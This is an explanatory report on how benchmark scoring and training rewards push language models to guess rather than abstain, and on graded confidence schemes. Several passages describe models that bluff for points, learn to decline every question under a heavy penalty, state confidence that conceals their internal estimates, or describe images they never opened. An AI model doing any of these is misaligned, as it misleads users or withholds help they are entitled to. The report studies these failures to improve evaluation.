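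Later training could teach a model to report uncertainty. But developers compare models largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". The paper examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

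In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen o4-mini, the worse model.

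### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues would rather change how existing benchmarks score errors than add more special tests for false statements, because those tests rarely influence rankings. They would also tell the model the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". The instructions might say that a right answer gains 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and an error earns none. By Chow's rule, both schemes make answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They are equivalent because subtracting 0.75 from the second scheme's scores of 1, 0.75 and 0, then dividing by 0.25, gives the first scheme's 1, 0 and −3.

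To test the idea, they examined which scoring rules would favour a simple method of reducing false answers. The model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This table shows the results on SimpleQA when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
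|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

All four models would score worse with the check under plain accuracy, but better with it under a penalty of 1 point per error, even if nobody told them about the penalty. Much of the effect therefore comes from the penalty itself, but stating it also lets the model adapt. When Kalai and colleagues told the models about the penalty, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that errors carried no penalty, so it should always guess, raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

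Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped at every announced penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the model picked the better of its two drafts instead of abstaining, so the gain of one or two points there is little evidence about abstention. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model might learn to be careful only when the prompt looks like an exam with negative marking. They also admit that "right", "wrong" and "abstained" are too few outcomes, since a model gets no credit for "probably" or for a partial answer. Choosing the penalty is also difficult, because the right one depends on how an error would affect the user. Kalai and colleagues reply that even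 an arbitrary penalty is fair if the model is told about it.

A more practical objection is that the announcement may not change how models behave. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models school maths problems, medical exam questions and hard science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, much as the RiskEval tests found. Kalai and colleagues' models, by contrast, abstained more as the threshold rose. The wording could explain this, because the researchers offered a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. But a small trial with penalties gave similar results, so the kind of question may matter more. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a failure to recall a date may be easier for a model to detect than a mistake in its reasoning.

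### How benchmarks of 2026 score abstention

Some prominent tests now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. In November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. The company later removed questions that had become too easy. The top score on the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was 54 at the start of November 2026.

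Gemini 4 Carbon led, although Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published scores imply that Gemini got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude got 68% right and 22% wrong. Claude is therefore the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. An accuracy table would not show this. But the penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is also a choice, and it makes guessing worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure, which is too low a threshold for a question about a drug dose.

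Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. A model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. An earlier ranking placed a model with only about a billion parameters first, at 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it didn't know. So the rate is useful only alongside the model's accuracy.

Other benchmarks have changed less. In September 2026, the ten tests in Artificial Analysis's main index included AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, which was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". The company's version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a significant invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement. That discourages invention but doesn't reward a lawyer's assistant for pointing out what it could not establish.

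### Three rewards instead of two

Developers can also build the penalty into training, which changes the model itself, unlike putting the penalty in a prompt. Reasoning models often learn by trial and error, with a program that awards 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. In a method called Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues still give 0 for "I don't know" but subtract *λ* points for a wrong answer.

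They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, it answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only about 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to abstain selectively rather than just more often.

With a penalty of 20, however, the model learned to decline every puzzle. Its error rate was therefore zero, so a developer who reported only that figure would miss the failure. With a penalty of 10, the model nearly did the same, declining 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but by step 300 this had fallen to about 10%. One likely explanation for the failure at 20 is that answering improves the expected score only if the model is right more than 95% of the time. Early in training it isn't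 that accurate, so it stops answering and then has no right answers to learn from.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harder competition maths. The last column of this table shows the results of applying a penalty of 10 to each version's answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | −25 |
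| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 35 |

With a penalty of 1, the model lost only one right answer for about every five errors it avoided. When the penalty was raised to 10, it lost about seven more right answers for each further error it avoided. The higher penalty is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does five times as much.

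A single model that adjusted to any penalty would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

The separate models can still produce something like graded answers if they work in sequence. The most cautious model tries first, and if it declines, the next one tries, down to the model trained with no penalty. On the maths problems, the sequence got 90% right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. The position in the sequence of the model that answers then serves as a rough confidence category.

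However, the label for each stage has to be based on the questions that reach that stage. The final model was right on 88.6% of problems overall but, judging by the results with and without it, on only about 32% of the problems that all the other models had declined. Cytologists face the same problem when they quote a cancer rate from a selected group of patients.

### Announcing rewards in the prompt

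Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to state its confidence, tells it how answers will be scored, and gives it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. These scores appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

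Their test is designed to catch a model that hedges everything. Whenever the model abstains, they ask it for its best guess anyway. They can then measure the share of errors that abstention caught and the share of right answers that the model still gave, and combine the two:

targeting = errors caught + right answers kept − 1

A model scores 0 if it answers everything, which keeps every right answer but catches no errors, or if it declines everything, which catches every error but keeps no right answers. It can approach 1 only by declining the questions it would get wrong and answering the others.

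The table shows results on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and works. The "confidence cut-off" rows come from ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping as many as I-CALM did.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers | Errors caught | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
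| GPT-5 mini | Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence cut-off | 45% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 81% |

When Llama was simply allowed to say "I don't know", it declined almost every question. I-CALM prevented this, and Zong and colleagues report that it targeted abstentions 28.7% better on average than a confidence cut-off did. But that average depends heavily on the 78% improvement for Llama, an old and weak model. The improvement was 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5 mini did 8% worse with I-CALM. For a stronger model, asking for a confidence level and applying a cut-off may be just as good.

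The three instructions have different effects. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence, its coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and it withheld many more right answers. When they removed the reward scheme instead, coverage rose to 76%, and the share of wrong answers also rose.

The models don't seem to calculate with the rewards, however. In a version without the principles, multiplying the penalty for an error by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was more than 99% sure, but the share of wrong answers hardly changed. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still gave about two thirds of its right answers, even though each earned 1 point and abstaining earned 40. An announced reward therefore works more like a hint about how cautious to be than like a payoff to maximize, and a developer has to find the right hint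 by experiment.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The methods so far mainly produce an answer or an abstention. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to attach a probability to every answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared part is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27 and stating 50% gives 0.35. The expected reward falls by the square of the distance from the true probability, so understating confidence by 30 points carries the same penalty as overstating it by 30.

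The point for a right answer also keeps the model from giving wrong answers on purpose. If a model earned points only for accurate confidence, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. Under the full formula, the absurd answer earns 0, while a sincere answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence.

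Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, preserves the incentive to answer correctly. The logarithmic rule is also proper, but it punishes confident errors without limit. Under it, a sincere answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, so the absurd answer would earn a higher reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares their method, RLCR, with ordinary training that rewards only right answers.

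| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate but worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions. RLCR was almost as accurate and much better calibrated, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 points on other datasets. That gap is large enough that a user who sees "80%" on a new kind of question can't assume the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

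Even the calibration error of 0.03 makes the model look better at judging its answers than it is. A program that attached "62%" to every HotpotQA answer would have almost no calibration error, because 62% of the answers are right. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. So on this dataset RLCR mostly learned its average accuracy, with a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A study should therefore also report how well a model's confidence separates the two.

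The RLCR model was also better calibrated because it writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered more than the analysis.

But the reward covers only the number. A model gets the same reward for "40%" whether it correctly notes in its analysis that a paragraph is missing or makes up another reason for doubt. Reinforced Hesitation likewise gives every "I don't know" a score of 0. A developer who wanted models to give the right reason, as radiologists do when they report a mammogram as incomplete, would have to reward that separately. HotpotQA would be a good dataset to start with, since the researchers know which paragraphs they removed.

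### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A developer can also leave the model alone and decide afterwards which answers to show. Zong and colleagues describe two ways to choose a confidence cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee about errors. The general procedure uses a set of questions with known answers that played no part in training:

1. Choose a target, such as no more than 5% errors among the answers shown.
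2. For each possible cut-off, count the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
4. Keep the cut-offs for which this upper limit is below the target, and use the one with the highest coverage.

Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of the answers above a cut-off to be wrong. In a test, 500 answers are above the cut-off and 15 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, and the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is about 4.6%, so the cut-off passes. But a developer who tries ten cut-offs has ten chances to pass one by luck. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each cut-off. It raises the upper limit to about 5.6%, so the same cut-off fails. Even if every answer is right, it takes 59 answers to support a 5% limit for one cut-off, and 104 if there are ten.

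The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any one answer, and it no longer holds if users start asking different questions or the developer updates the model. It also doesn't set a minimum for how many questions the model answers. When GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of PopQA questions, 22% of its answers were still wrong, so a 5% error target might leave it answering almost none. A developer who advertises the error limit should therefore also publish the share of questions the model answers.

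### Giving less detail

A model can give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be right, instead of abstaining. Cytologists do this when they report a "follicular neoplasm" without saying whether it is cancer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If it answers "30 September", it is probably bluffing, when "sometime in autumn" might be all it can support. Adding an honest probability to the exact date would not help, because a 1 in 365 chance is useless to the reader.

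The paper suggests that a model should give the most useful response that meets the required confidence. Suppose a model is 40% sure that a bridge opened in 1954, 90% sure that it opened in the 1950s and 99% sure that it opened in the twentieth century. If a reader needs 75% confidence, the best answer is "the 1950s".

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so a benchmark needs to assign points to each level of detail. For a question about when something happened, the correct year could earn 1 point, the correct decade 0.5 and the correct century 0.1, while any error could lose 3 points.

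| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 40% | −1.4 |
| The 1950s | 90% | 0.15 |
| The twentieth century | 99% | 0.07 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 |

Awarding fewer points for vaguer answers keeps a model from always giving answers that can't be wrong. If all three levels earned 1 point, it would always name the century. But how many points each level should earn depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to know which building code applied may need only the decade, while a historian may need the year. Readers can also miss that a vague answer leaves out a detail the model doubted. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people trusted answers more when the doubtful details were vague than when they were highlighted, so the model should add that it isn't sure of the exact year.

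### Calibrated is not the same as honest

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and honest if it matches the model's internal estimate. Suppose a model internally estimates a 90% chance of being right for half of its answers and 50% for the rest, and both estimates are accurate. If it states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated but conceals a difference that it could have reported. Another model might be honest but badly calibrated, stating 95% because that is its internal estimate, when only 70% of those answers are right.

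Damani and colleagues' reward discourages the concealment, since stating 70% for every answer averages a reward of 0.49 and stating the honest figures averages 0.53. But it also rewards the overconfident model for stating 70%, whatever its internal estimate. Training might lower that estimate to 70%, or it might only teach the model to state a lower number. Both get the same reward, so a good calibration score can't distinguish them.

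A developer can also get calibrated confidence estimates without asking the model. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict when the ordinarily trained model was right, and the classifier's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07. Such estimates would be useful to a reader, but they are not evidence that the model is honest about its uncertainty.

Penalising wrong answers can make a model's "I don't know" misleading. Comparing the maths models trained with penalties of 0 and 10 suggests that the more cautious model could have solved about three quarters of the problems it declined. It had learned to say "I don't know" when it was not sure enough to risk losing 10 points. A graded scheme could avoid this by letting the model give a probable answer and label it as probable.

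Honesty is much harder to test than calibration, because nobody has a reliable way to measure what a model believes. The probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer are one possible measure, but Damani and colleagues note that a model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, and then writes it with high probability whether or not it is right. Zong and colleagues treat stated confidence as a useful signal without assuming that it faithfully reflects the model's internal uncertainty.

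Consistency offers a partial check. If only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidence levels for them should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar datasets. When the total exceeds 100%, either the model's internal estimates contradict one another or its reports don't match them.

For questions like those in the benchmarks, readers mostly need calibration, which an answer key can confirm. Honesty matters more where no key exists, such as when a user asks whether the model actually examined a scan before describing it. The answer lies only in the model's own processing, and a reward based on exam questions does not directly train the model to disclose it.

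## What would a graded scheme for AI answers need in order to work?

A graded scheme would need a short list of standard responses, evidence of how often each one is right, and a next step that users actually take. Researchers and companies have published plenty of lists, but much less about how reliable the responses are and very little about what users do with them.

### Published proposals

One early proposal sorts answers by the reason for doubt. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, noted that language models had no established norms for conveying certainty, and suggested three categories with different remedies:

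- The outcome varies, as a driving time does. The system should give a range.
- The model lacks knowledge, for instance about a car released after its training. It should admit this, look the answer up or give an estimate with its confidence.
- The question is ambiguous, such as one about fuel economy that doesn't specify city or motorway driving. The system should ask, or give both answers.

They also found that a model's answers can give a clue to the reason. When they asked GPT-3.5 the same question 25 times with some randomness, ambiguous questions often produced separate clusters of answers, whereas answers about delivery times varied around a plausible value. They tested only a few question templates, on a model that is now very old.

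*Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) uses three levels of uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, the system gives a full answer with a disclaimer; when it is medium, a partial answer with a source to consult; and when it is high, a warning and a referral to an expert. A simple program assigns the level by looking for words such as "possibly". It chose the right level for only 10 of 20 test questions, while always choosing "medium" would have been right for 8.

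The strongest evidence comes from the e-commerce company Shopify, where another AI system receives the category. Shopify's assistant passes merchants' requests to smaller specialised models. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two of these models to decline with a short reason and one of four labels: "ambiguous query", "insufficient input", "missing capability" or "misrouting", which means that another model should handle the request.

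In one example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The tool cannot filter by gender or age, but the old model searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant there were no such customers. The new model returned "missing capability" and named the unavailable filters, so the assistant could explain the limit and suggest other criteria. Experts reviewed 2,000 real requests and judged the new system successful on 84% and the old one on 71.5%. But Xie and colleagues did not test a model that declined without giving a reason, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

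Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers commercial software that checks a chatbot's answers against an organisation's written rules, as its *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains. The software has seven standard results, each with a recommended action. Suppose the rules grant parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service, and the chatbot tells someone with 18 months' service that she is eligible. If she hasn't said whether she works full-time, the software can't confirm the answer. It returns "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the answer is true and another in which it is false. Comparing the two shows which fact is missing, and AWS suggests asking the user for it.

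Even the best result, "valid", covers only what the software could translate into rules. AWS warns that a student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might pass if the rules don't mention fakes.

These lists don't match one another, and other researchers have their own. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists eight situations in which an AI agent should not act, and *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) lists five in which a robot should not answer a question about its surroundings. Differences are reasonable where the tasks differ, but a user who moved between products would have to learn new labels each time.

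### A breast-density report with three levels

*BreastXAgent* (Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima, 2026) describes a small system that adjusts its report to its confidence. The system sorts mammograms into the four BI-RADS classes of breast density and doesn't look for cancer itself. Density matters because dense tissue makes mammograms less sensitive and is linked to a higher risk of cancer. An existing classifier gives each class a probability, and the system uses the highest as its confidence. A language model then writes one of three reports, depending on that confidence.

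| Confidence | Report |
|---|---|
| 85% or more | Full report |
| 70% to just under 85% | Report with a qualification such as "moderate confidence" |
| Below 70% | Report with a disclaimer and no detailed interpretation |

Turab and colleagues report no validation of the 70% and 85% cut-offs. They don't explain why they chose them or say how often the classifier was right at each confidence level. Their tests on 160 images checked the wording of the reports, including whether it matched the confidence level and avoided unsupported medical claims. All the final reports passed, but a report could pass even if it named the wrong density.

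To validate the cut-offs, researchers would have to compare the system's classes with radiologists' and count the errors at each level. They would also need more than the 160 images. If 50 of those fell into one level and the classifier got 45 right, its true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

The system's reports also don't recommend a next step. The system replaces any draft that contains terms such as "biopsy", "follow-up" or "additional imaging" with a fixed text. That is a sensible precaution for a research tool that assesses only density, but a low-confidence report leaves the reader without advice on what to do, when the obvious advice would be to ask a radiologist.

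### An illustrative scheme with four responses

A simple scheme could combine the likelihood, the reason and the next step. This one is an untested illustration, and its examples use the parental leave rules described above.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Firm answer | "You are eligible, because you work full-time and have been here for 18 months." |
| Provisional answer, to be checked | "You are probably eligible, but your transfer may have reset your length of service. Check your start date with HR." |
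| Incomplete, with the missing item named | "The answer depends on whether you work full-time. Do you?" |
| No answer, with the reason | "The policy doesn't mention contractors, so I can't tell." |

Suppose a system with this scheme gets 1,000 questions. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0. Users can check an answer, which subtracts 0.3 points. A check catches every error, so a wrong answer that someone checks loses only 0.3 points.

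| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Score if answered | Score if answered and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 95% | 525 | 455 |
| 200 | 60% | −200 | 60 |
| 100 | 20% | −300 | −10 |

The system scores 25 if it answers everything. Under binary refusal, it answers only the 700 questions it is 95% likely to get right, and scores 525. Under the graded scheme, it gives firm answers to the same 700, provisional answers to the next 200, and "incomplete" or "no answer" to the last 100. It then scores 585 if users check every provisional answer, but only 325 if they check none.

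On average, each provisional answer gains 0.3 points if the user checks it and loses 1 point if not. The graded scheme therefore beats binary refusal only if users check at least about 77% of provisional answers. Its advantage comes from showing users which answers are worth checking. If they checked all 1,000 answers from a system without labels, the score would be 505, worse than binary refusal.

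If users do check, the same points also determine the category boundaries. Checking an answer is better than withholding it if the answer has more than a 30% chance of being right. Above 92.5%, the expected loss from errors is smaller than the loss from a check, so the answer should be firm. A developer who knew the real losses could choose cut-offs this way instead of picking round numbers.

The calculation gives no credit for naming a missing detail. Suppose 40 of the last 100 questions lacked only one detail, and supplying it raised the chance of a right answer to 95%. Firm answers to those questions would then add 30 points, minus a deduction for the users' time.

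Reaching 77% would be difficult. Almost half of the "probably benign" cases in the largest mammogram study had no follow-up, and people who saw a percentage for each step of an AI's argument did fewer web searches.

An AI system could avoid this problem by running its own version of a reflex test, such as searching for evidence or consulting a second model, before it shows a provisional answer. With these scores, an automatic check that carries a 0.3-point penalty would be worthwhile if it caught at least 81% of errors.

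### Questions with no stable base rate

Radiologists could set a 2% limit on the risk of cancer for "probably benign" findings because they had followed thousands of similar ones. A general chatbot answers questions about tax, toothache and medieval history, and the mix changes constantly, so the accuracy of its provisional answers could change too. If that accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, users would have to check 95% of those answers for the graded scheme to beat binary refusal.

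The problem is smaller for systems with a narrow task. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes an assistant that sales staff used for about two years to query a company's database. Their questions had a few recurring forms, such as how much of a product a city had sold. The assistant matched each question to one of a few thousand templates and asked the user to confirm the match before calculating anything. It asked for any missing details, and if no template fitted, it suggested the nearest questions it could answer.

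This design doesn't need a confidence estimate, because the assistant can't run a query without a template. Wu advises against it when most questions are new, or when a refusal is worse than an error, as in brainstorming. Wu publishes no accuracy figures, so the assistant shows that such a scheme is feasible but not how well it works.

The share of requests that call for abstention can differ even within one product. At Shopify, the researchers' software predicted a share of 23.8% for one specialised model and less than 2% for the other. A limit like the 10% ceiling on uncertain thyroid samples would be far too strict for the first model and too loose for the second. The company that deploys a system could still set a limit for each task, because it can see what its users ask. It should treat an unusually high rate as a reason to investigate, not as a breach of a hard cap.

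A general chatbot could leave out the likelihood and give only the reason and the next step, as radiologists do with "incomplete" mammograms.

### Finding out which answers were right

Pathologists eventually learn whether many suspicious nodules were cancer, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns whether the repair the chatbot suggested fixed a user's boiler. Complaints are a poor substitute because they come only from users who noticed an error and bothered to report it, which is another form of verification bias.

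Companies can find both mistaken refusals and failures to refuse by auditing a random sample of requests. Two outside experts independently judged each of the 2,000 Shopify requests, and a third settled disagreements. When the specialised models declined a request, the experts agreed 93% of the time, but the models declined only 70% of the requests they should have. A company that reviewed only the refusals would have missed the other 30%.

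An audit of the provisional category could be smaller. By checking 100 randomly chosen answers, experts could estimate the share that were right to within about 10 percentage points. They would have to draw the sample from all the answers the system labelled provisional, because mislabelled ones affect users too.

Deployers would have to pay for these audits, but someone else should choose the samples and publish the results. AI graders would be cheaper. Xie and colleagues used one for part of their evaluation, and it agreed with experts on 88% of cases, which is good enough to spot a large change but not to certify a low error rate. No grader can check answers that depend on the future, such as whether a treatment will work, without following up with the user.

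### When no second test exists

Many questions to a chatbot have no equivalent of a biopsy or an HPV test. In the illustration, a provisional answer that nobody can check loses a point on average, so the system should withhold it. If the stakes were lower and the penalty for an error were only 1 point, however, an unchecked answer with a 60% chance of being right would gain 0.2 points on average, and a user might reasonably want it.

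Sometimes the system can still give a less specific answer. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) explores this approach. If the system lacks a fact it needs, it can ask for it without running a second test.

Language models often fill in missing facts instead of prompting the user for them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models did this silently in 41.1% of cases. The paper is about people who represent themselves in court and may not know which facts matter. They can't correct an assumption they don't know about, so the "incomplete" response has to name the missing fact.

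A deadline could keep requests from staying incomplete indefinitely, as the 30-day rule does when radiologists are waiting for earlier mammograms. It would be of little use in an ordinary chat, where the user can reply at any time, but it makes more sense for AI agents that work on long tasks without supervision. The company running the agent could, for example, require it to pass an unanswered question to a named employee after a day. The company shouldn't require the agent to reach a conclusion by then, since that would reward guessing.

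### Keeping categories up to date

A category can become inaccurate when a developer replaces the model. Users will waste time on checks if the new model gets 95% of its "provisional" answers right, and will trust those answers too much if it gets only 40% right. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Yang and colleagues found that prompts with missing details were twice as likely as complete ones to get worse results after a change of model or prompt. The "incomplete" category may therefore need the most frequent testing.

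Humpherys and Jones propose that developers of medical AI give every component a version number and repeat the validation whenever the model, the patients or the display changes. The same rule would suit other graded systems. The developer could test each new version on a fixed set of questions before release, and the deployer could repeat the test with its own users' questions.

Geneticists sometimes reclassify an uncertain variant, although the news often doesn't reach the patient. An AI company could similarly run old provisional answers through a better model and notify users whose answers had changed. Users with accounts would be easier to notify than genetics patients, but the company would have to store their questions, and many people would not want it to keep a record of their medical or legal problems. It would be better to start with an employer or hospital that already keeps such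 records.

### Overuse and blame avoidance

A category for uncertain answers can attract cases that don't belong in it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when researchers added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions, every model they tested abstained much more. Without that option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. That result somewhat overstates the problem, since a model that guesses will get half of such questions right, but it still suggests that merely offering a category can increase its use.

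Companies have their own reason to overuse "provisional". If an answer is wrong, they can say the user should have checked it. In the illustration, suppose a cautious company also labels the 700 reliable answers provisional. Even if users check every provisional answer, the score falls from 585 to 515, below the score for binary refusal. In practice, users who keep finding that the answers are right would probably stop checking, and then they would miss errors in the doubtful ones.

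A usage limit alone wouldn't solve this, because a company could meet it by relabelling doubtful answers as firm. An audit of how answers turned out would expose both overuse and underuse of the provisional label. The company is using the label too often if nearly all provisional answers prove right, and too rarely if many firm answers prove wrong. The auditor should be independent of the company. A hospital or government department could make such audits a condition of buying the system, and regulators could require them where errors are dangerous. Consumers who use a free chatbot have no comparable bargaining power.

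### Limits of the comparison with the professions

The medical systems described here developed around fixed questions, such as whether a lump is cancer. Their reports usually go first to a doctor, who can explain the category to the patient. Despite their medical training, many Scottish consultants misunderstood "low probability" on a lung scan. A chatbot's reply usually goes straight to someone who has never seen its labels defined, so the labels have to be clear without a definition.

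Professionals can also show others the evidence behind their doubts. A second radiologist can look at the same images and judge whether an extra view is needed. A language model's stated reason for abstaining is harder to check, as when GPT-6 Astra declined to answer questions about satellite images it had not opened.

The medical evidence for these categories is also weaker than their long use might suggest. Most of the studies show that the categories separate high-risk from low-risk patients, but they rarely compare patients whose doctors used a category with similar patients whose doctors did not. The randomised trials of uncertain smears are stronger, but they tested how doctors should respond to an uncertain result, not whether laboratories should have the category.

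AI developers can test and correct a graded scheme more easily than the professions can. A developer can run the same 10,000 questions through a model with and without a provisional category, and randomly assign users to one version or the other. No laboratory could ask a cytologist to read 10,000 slides twice under different rules. A developer can also correct a badly placed cut-off for every user at once, whereas a professional body has to persuade thousands of examiners to change their habits. The same reach means that a developer's mistake affects every user too.
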